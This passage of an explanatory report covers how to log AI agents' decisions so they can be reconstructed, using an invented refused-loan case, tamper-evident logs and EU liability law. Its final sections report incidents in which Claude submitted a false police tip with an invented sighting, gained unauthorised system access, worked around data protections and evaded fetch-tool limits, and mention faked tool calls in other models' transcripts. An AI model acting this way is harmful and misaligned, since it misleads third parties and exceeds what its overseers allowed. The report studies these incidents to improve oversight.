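       h12     h34            h56     h78
      /  \    /  \           /  \    /  \
     h1  h2  h3  h4         h5  h6  h7  h8
```

To prove that event 6, the income of 2,150 euros, is in the log, the lender hands over the event and the hashes h5, h78 and h1234. The applicant's lawyer hashes event 6 to get h6, combines it with h5 to get h56, combines that with h78 to get h5678, and combines that with h1234 to get the root. If the result matches the root that an auditor received on 3 March, nobody has changed event 6 since then. The lawyer doesn't need to see any other entry, which protects other applicants.

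Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, the proof for a log of a million entries contains about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach built a logging system on such a tree in 2009. Unlike Schneier and Kelsey, they assumed that the company running the log might be dishonest, so outside auditors regularly challenge it. The company has to prove that particular entries are still in the log and that today's log extends the one the auditors saw before. The protection therefore depends on the auditors making these checks. For a log of 80 million events, the proof for one entry took about 3 KB, while a hash chain might need 800 MB. The system also lets a company delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else, which would help with the GDPR.

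Website certificates have used the same idea for more than a decade. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published a specification for public certificate logs in 2013 and a revised, experimental version in 2021. An IETF working group called SCITT has been extending the approach to signed statements of any kind, with a focus on software supply chains. A company signs a statement, a log operator adds it to a Merkle tree and returns a signed receipt, and anyone can later check the statement against the receipt. A lender could register a hash of each decision record this way without revealing the record's contents.

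A dishonest log operator could still show one version of the log to the applicant and another to the regulator. To detect this, observers have to compare the roots they received.

Tamper-evident logging should be fast enough for a lender. Solozobov cites a Merkle-tree logger for clinical AI that handled bursts of 12,000 events a second. Another design needed about 8 KB of integrity data per device per hour, however many events occurred. Full decision records are larger than the entries in such tests and would take longer to process, but a lender would have far fewer to log.

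### False and missing entries

If the income service sends a wrong figure and the lender logs it correctly, every hash will still match. According to Solozobov, a trace faithfully records the data the system received, even if that data was wrong. He gives the example of a fraud detector that would score a transaction 0.85 with correct data but scores it 0.62 with outdated data, so nobody reviews it. The record of that decision looks like the record of a harmless transaction. He says identifying the affected decisions requires both the eventual outcomes and an independent check against the original source.

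Wrong refusals are easier to discover if the people affected complain, as the applicant did. Solozobov notes that wrong decisions against people can stay just as invisible when those people have no practical way to appeal.

Hash chains and Merkle trees also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. If the agent called the income service twice, got a figure of 2,400 euros the first time, and the software recorded only the second reply, the log would be intact but misleading. Numbering the entries doesn't help if the missing event never got a number.

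Split custody helps detect tampering because another company has its own record of the call. If the income service billed the lender for 412 calls on 3 March and the lender's log contains 411, somebody should look for the missing one. The comparison works only if the service keeps its records long enough and doesn't share the lender's interest in hiding the call.

### Does product liability law reward keeping records?

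A company may prefer not to keep a detailed log that could be used against it. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), changes this incentive for some AI products. It covers products marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.) Software counts as a product, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

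The refused loan falls outside the Directive, which provides compensation for death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data. Under recital 24, purely financial loss and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. But the Directive could apply if the software company also sold an agent that controls home heating, and a fault in it flooded a customer's house.

The customer normally has to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the flood. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", as far as is necessary and proportionate. If the company fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also require the company to present its logs in an understandable form. According to recital 42, disclosure can include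 new documents that the company has to compile from the evidence it holds.

The phrase "at the defendant's disposal" is the weak point, because it seems to reward companies for keeping few records. A company can't disclose a log that it never made, or one that it lawfully deleted before the dispute, so on a natural reading it hasn't failed to disclose anything.

Other provisions reduce the benefit of having no logs. The court also presumes a defect if the product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Under Recital 46, this includes products that lack the means to log their operation when EU or national law requires it. The recital doesn't clearly cover a company that had the logging function but deleted the logs after six months.

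A customer who faces excessive technical difficulty in proving a defect, or its causal link to the damage, can also benefit from a presumption if she shows that the defect or link is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. Sparse logs add to her difficulty, which makes the presumption easier to obtain.

The company may rebut any of these presumptions, but it needs evidence. The customer has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right generally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear. A company that deletes its logs after six months may therefore lack the evidence to defend itself if it is sued years later.

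On balance, the Directive gives honest manufacturers a moderate incentive to keep records. A company that expects its logs to show it was at fault may still be better off not keeping them, unless the law requires it to.

The Directive also does little about split custody, because it doesn't harmonise the rules for obtaining evidence from third parties. National law therefore decides whether the customer can get records from a model vendor she hasn't sued. If the vendor's model was a defective component, she could sue the vendor as well, and the disclosure duty would then apply to it.

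In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive for decisions like the refused loan. It would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk AI systems to preserve and disclose evidence, and presume a breach of their duty of care if they refused to comply. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so the lender's main incentive to keep good records is still its duty to demonstrate compliance with the GDPR.

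## What must be captured for an agent's decision to be reconstructable

Whatever its reasons for keeping records, the lender has to settle what goes into them before the agent runs. An agent needs a fuller record than a fixed formula does, for several reasons:

- It chooses its steps during the run.
- Some of its tools have side effects. Searching the lending policies changes nothing, but nobody can take back a refusal letter.
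- It may carry notes in memory from one session to the next.
- It may hand part of the work to another agent.

When agents delegate work and a person confirms the result, there may be no single point at which the decision was made. Suppose the loan agent asks a second agent to check the applicant's income. The second agent finds 2,400 euros on the application form and 2,150 euros at the income service, and returns only the lower figure. The loan agent uses it to calculate 43.0% and recommends refusal, and the officer confirms. The officer formally made the decision, but the second agent largely determined it by choosing which figure to return.

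Solozobov describes an agent system's decision as a graph of smaller decisions, each with its own inputs, reasons and output. He calls this decision diffusion and argues that a single record can't capture such a decision.

### Mahale's levels and requirements

Mahale gives the most detailed list of what to capture. He started with causal tests on recorded runs and worked out what a record must contain to make them possible. He defines four levels, each of which includes the ones below it. L0 is what the AI Act will require, in as much detail as the provider chooses. At L1, an investigator can put the steps in order. At L2, they can re-run one step while holding the rest fixed. At L3, the finding should withstand a hostile reader's scrutiny.

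#### L1: ordering the steps

- R1: Every step carries the identifier of the run, its position in it, and the identifier of the step whose output it used.
- R2: Every step has a type (model call, tool call, retrieval, memory read, memory write or branch).
- R3: The record contains each step's inputs and outputs, or hashes of them if the content itself stays retrievable.
- R4: A recorded, versioned rule that involves no model call determines the outcome.

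R1 needs a small change for the loan, because the recommendation used the output of four earlier steps rather than one. R4 can be met even though a language model wrote the recommendation, because ordinary code can read "refuse" or "approve" from a fixed field in the model's reply. Mahale wants to avoid having a second model judge what the first one decided, because the second model's variation would be mixed with the effect under study.

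He thinks most monitoring tools already deliver L1. This seems optimistic, since OpenTelemetry's default settings leave out prompts and tool results, which R3 requires.

#### L2: re-running one step

- R5: Each random choice comes from a recorded key that depends only on the run, the step and the number of the repetition.
- R6: The record keeps the probabilities from which the model drew each token, or an adequate summary of them.
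- R7: The record identifies the model version, its numerical precision, the serving software, the chip, and whether the server was batch-invariant.
- R8: Every tool declares whether it has no side effects, is safe to repeat, has effects that someone can reverse, or has effects that make it unsafe to re-run.
- R9: The record stores any outside data that a tool read, with the time of reading.

R5 is needed because software often draws random numbers from one long sequence. If the re-run includes one extra tool call that uses a random number, every later step gets a different number than it did in March, and the investigator can no longer tell which differences come from the change under test. If each random number is instead derived from a key such as "run 4711, step 7, repetition 1", step 7 gets the same number whatever happened before it.

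Under R8, a re-run must block any call to an unsafe tool and record that it did so. Otherwise, a reader wouldn't know that the re-run had left out that call.

#### L3: defending the finding

- R10: The log lasts as long as the technical documentation, which is ten years.
- R11: Either one company answers for the whole run, or every company stores a shared identifier and the documentation names who holds which part.
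- R12: Measured effects keep their plus or minus signs, and any ratio comes with a count of the cases in which it had no valid value.

R12 guards against figures that look precise but mean little. In one of Mahale's examples, a step has a direct effect of −0.10 on the outcome and an effect of +0.40 through a later step, for a total of +0.30. Dividing 0.40 by 0.30 would imply that 133% of the effect passed through the later step. A lender that reported such a percentage without the signs would hide that the step both lowered and raised the outcome.

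### What the requirements cost

Mahale judges that R1, R2, R4, R7, R8 and R12 add little overhead because they change what the software records more than how much it records. The overhead of R3 and R9 grows with the number and length of runs. R10 and R11 are matters of policy, and a provider can't meet R11 alone.

R6 requires the most storage. In the example trace, the final model call read 3,912 tokens, roughly 16 KB of text, and wrote 240. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and each probability takes two bytes, the probabilities for the 240-token reply take up 48 MB, about 3,000 times as much as the prompt. Keeping only the 20 likeliest tokens at each position would cut this to about 40 KB, but would make a later test less exact. Mahale accepts that companies will probably negotiate for a weaker R6, and says that dropping it makes some results less certain but doesn't make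 attribution impossible.

R5 requires no extra work if engineers design it in, but nobody can add it after a run, because the run has already used its random numbers. Mahale therefore considers it the most important requirement to adopt early. Much the same is true of anything the software held only briefly, such as a tool's reply or the contents of the officer's screen.

No provider has tried to meet the specification, and Mahale reasoned about the costs but did not measure them. A lender that uses a vendor's model depends on the vendor for R5, R6 and most of R7, so L2 is realistic mainly for lenders that run their own model. Other lenders can still get a rougher answer about the score by repeating the whole assessment, and the complaint about the income needs only L1.

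### What the twelve requirements leave out

Mahale's list is about which step caused an outcome and includes little about whether anyone was entitled to take that step. Complaints usually involve both questions.

#### Who authorised the step

When one agent delegates to another, Solozobov wants a record of the task and its constraints, of what the second agent had permission to do, and of which agent produced which part of the result. For the income check, it might look like this:

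```
from:       loan agent, acting for the lender's credit team
to:         income agent
task:       confirm monthly income for application 4711
may:        read the application, query the income service
may not:    contact the applicant or her employer,
            choose between conflicting figures
returned:   2,150 euros (reply R-58113)
```

With this record, an employee could see that the second agent violated its instructions when it dropped the 2,400 euros from the form, whereas an ordinary log would show only a successful call.

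Solozobov asks for a structured note of the mandate the model was working under and the limits it checked, not for its private reasoning. Since a model's stated reasons may be untrue, he wants such notes backed by checks in ordinary code. Here, the code could reject any reply that returns one figure when the sources contain two. His proposals are analytical, and he hasn't built them.

#### Which policy governed

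An agent's search rarely returns only the right document. On 3 March it might return policy version 7, a draft of version 8 with the 45% cap, and an exception for existing customers. All three would go into the prompt, and a log of retrieved documents would list them side by side.

Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, separates the records that an agent cites as its authority (C) from the records that actually govern the case (G). The citations are sound if C contains nothing outside G, and complete if it contains everything in G that the decision needs:

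> sound: C ⊆ G
> complete: G ⊆ C

If the loan agent cites version 7 and the customer exception, its citations are complete but unsound, even though the refusal is the same.

Salas tested this on five invented company decisions, running each three times, with 13 records that included drafts, expired waivers and research notes. A model that worked directly from the search results chose the right action in all 15 runs, but in six it cited records that had no authority over the case. The search had found every governing policy, and the prompt had told the model to reject drafts and similar records. When a separate step first decided which records applied, one version of the system made no such mistakes and another made two. The sample is tiny and Salas wrote the cases himself, but the result is a good reason not to treat a citation as proof that the cited record had authority over the decision.

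The lender shouldn't need a model to choose which policy applies to the loan. Ordinary code can look up the policy in force on 3 March for a loan of 12,000 euros, then record that policy and the reason it applied.

Salas also tried having software block any decision whose file lacked a required kind of document. This worked on his own cases, but on 30 synthetic files prepared separately, it caught all 23 incomplete ones and also blocked all seven complete ones. A lender should test such a rule on its real files before letting it block any decisions.

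#### Which memories the agent used

Suppose that in January, after a different case, the agent saved a note: "If the form and the income service disagree, use the service." On 3 March it reads the note and follows it. The note works like a lending policy, but nobody at the lender approved it.

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) suggest asking six things about each item an agent retains: what permits it to influence an action, which users or tasks it covers, whether anyone can revise it, where it came from, whether anyone can undo decisions based on it, and whether it counts as evidence, a preference, a policy or a command. Across the 435 works they surveyed, they found more attention to storing and retrieving such items than to governing them.

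R2 requires memory reads to be labeled and R3 requires their contents to be stored, so a record at L1 would contain the note's text but not necessarily its origin. The lender should store the identifier and version of each entry the agent read, record which run created it, and keep old versions when the agent rewrites its notes.

Agents often condense old sessions into summaries, which can destroy the links between corrections and records. In one of Salas's tests, a model had to recover the records connected with the second of two corrections in a history too long for its prompt. With a structured record of versions and sources, it succeeded in all 40 attempts in each of three set-ups. With a model-written summary, it succeeded in 1, 7 and 0 of 40. When the history fit in the prompt, the plain transcript worked as well as the structured record.

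#### What the reviewer saw

Mahale's step types don't include a human decision. *Agentic process evidence*, a format for software development, requires the name of an accountable owner and has optional fields for reviewers and for the policies an agent had in its context. But it lists no field for what a reviewer had on screen. The lender has to add one, and it should record what the screen displayed at the time, since a later version of the software may lay out the same case differently.

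### The full list for the refused loan

The table combines Mahale's requirements with these additions. It assumes that the income check went to a second agent and that the January note existed.

| Item | In the loan case | Recording approach that supplies it | Legal duty that calls for it | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of steps and links between them | application to confirmation | event log or trace; PROV graph for the links | AI Act Article 12, in part | what happened |
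| Values each step received and returned | 2,150 and 925 euros, score of 612 | event log or decision record; trace or PROV graph if it stores content | Consumer Credit Directive for income and debts; GDPR Article 15 | all four |
| Governing policy | version 7, 40% cap, in force for this loan | decision record; lineage for the version | GDPR Article 15; AI Act Article 86 | whether the lender followed its rules |
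| Authority and its limits | agent may recommend; officer 118 may decide up to 20,000 euros | decision record; PROV graph for who acted for whom | GDPR Article 22, for the officer | whether the lender followed its rules |
| Delegated tasks | income check by the second agent | PROV graph or trace; decision record for the limits | none specific | what happened |
| Memory entries | January note to prefer the income service | event log or PROV graph, if it covers memory | GDPR Article 15, if the note affected the result | why the lender refused |
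| What the officer saw | 43.0% and 40%, but not the income | decision record with an added field | GDPR Article 22 | whether the lender followed its rules |
| Complete prompt and reply | 3,912 tokens in, 240 out | event log or PROV graph; trace if switched on | none specific | why, and what would have changed the outcome |
| Model, settings and software | model-x, agent version 2.3 | lineage or trace | AI Act Article 12, in part | what would have changed the outcome |
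| Random keys and token probabilities | probably with the vendor, if anywhere | none as standard | none | why, if the score mattered |
| Tools that are unsafe to repeat | the refusal letter | none as standard | none | what would have changed the outcome |
| Identifiers shared with suppliers | request 9f3a27, reply R-58113 | event log or trace | none specific | what happened at the income service |

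Most of the legal entries are indirect, because the GDPR requires a true explanation but no particular log. The Consumer Credit Directive comes closest to naming a value that the lender must keep. The items needed to re-run the decision have the weakest legal support, so a lender that does only what the law requires will probably be able to explain the income and the cap but not the score.

A decision record with added fields covers the items that matter most for this complaint. It would still need an underlying event log or trace to capture the prompts and the order of the steps.

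Links between decisions and the facts behind them can also reveal a wrong refusal before anyone complains. If the record linked the refusal to the figure of 2,150 euros, the lender could have used the correction of 10 March to find the refusal and reopen the case eight months before the complaint. Salas tested a similar mechanism by changing a privacy rule that affected one of six tasks. Over three runs, the system with recorded links redid three tasks, while a system without them redid all 18. Both ended up to date. Both systems were told about the change, so the test doesn't show that either would have noticed it.

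### A real inquiry: the false tip to the police

The loan case is invented, and its facts are convenient. Anthropic's 2026 inquiry into its own models shows how well such a list works in practice.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages when it came to a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police a tip through the form there, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers this kind of case and three others, in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around a token or fee that protected data, or used URL shorteners to get past limits on its fetch tool.

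Investigators could establish what happened in some detail. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, but the website contained no description of the perpetrator. Establishing this discrepancy requires both the model's output and the contents of the page, and the latter is the kind of outside data that R9 covers. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives. That information came from the police, and a log on Anthropic's side couldn't have shown it.

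It is harder to say whether the model broke its rules. Bot Mutiny reports that the instructions told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic still classes such cases as forms that Claude should not have submitted. So even a complete record of an agent's limits can leave it unclear whether the agent broke them, if the limits didn't cover the action. A lender can reduce this problem by listing what its agent may do and forbidding everything else.

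The record also can't show why the model invented a sighting. To test possible causes by re-running the task, an investigator would need a copy of the website, because a re-run on the live page could send the police a second false tip. Anthropic didn't name the affected organisations, partly at their request, and gave less detail than it otherwise would have, so outsiders can't check most of the cases against those organisations' records.

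The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". An earlier inquiry had taken even longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them but missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company came across that set in August, while preparing transcripts for the evaluation organisation METR, and found the fourth case, which dated from January. If the company had kept its logs for only the AI Act's minimum of six months, that transcript would have been deleted by then.

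Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases and no others as serious.

In the January case the transcript had existed all along, but it was hard to know which transcripts to read. A field in each record for "internet access: yes or no" could help, but its value has to come from the connections the agent actually made, as recorded by software outside the agent's control. A value filled in from the intended settings would have been wrong here, because the tests were supposed to be offline and a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. *Agentic process evidence* gives another reason to record from outside, citing a review of a separate July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's models that found faked tool calls in about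 7% of the transcripts evaluated.

### Recording everything or recording by risk

Hu and colleagues make the strongest argument for recording every run in full. If safe parts can cause harm in combination, nobody can pick out the important steps in advance. Small discriminatory effects can also add up over thousands of decisions, none of which looks risky by itself. They also want the record to be continuous, so that somebody can intervene before harm is done. The police tip supports their case for full recording, since few people would have rated example tasks on random webpages as high-risk.

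Using a risk score to set the level of detail recorded also has a technical problem, because the same error that makes a decision wrong can lower its score. With Solozobov's fraud detector, for example, a system that set the level of detail this way would have kept the least evidence about the case that most needed it.

The arguments for recording by risk are privacy, the effort of searching and cost. The first two are serious. Full prompts contain far more about an applicant than a complaint is likely to need, and Anthropic's search shows how hard it is to search hundreds of millions of transcripts without a good index.

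There is little evidence on overhead, but recording itself seems to add little. Chawla and Koul reported delays of a few milliseconds at most, as did *Proof of Execution*. Working out which policy applies adds more. In Salas's experiment, doing this as a separate step raised the number of model calls by 40% in one version and 73% in the other, or by 20% and 37% if the calls that planned the searches are included. He didn't measure time, tokens or money.

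Storage is easy to estimate for a lender with 1,000 applications a day:

- A full decision record of 20 KB for each application comes to about 7 GB a year.
- Ten complete prompts and replies for each application, at 16 KB each, come to about 58 GB.
- The token probabilities behind the final reply alone come to about 17.5 TB.

The first two would fit on an ordinary laptop. So for credit decisions, cost is a reason to leave out most of the token probabilities, but not the prompts, tool results or officer's screen.

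Risk is still a sensible way to decide which uses of an agent need full records. The lender can record every loan assessment in full and keep much less about an agent that drafts staff emails, provided it decides this by type of task and before the run. The full records should include approvals, because an investigator who has only refusals can't check whether the agent treated successful applicants the same way.
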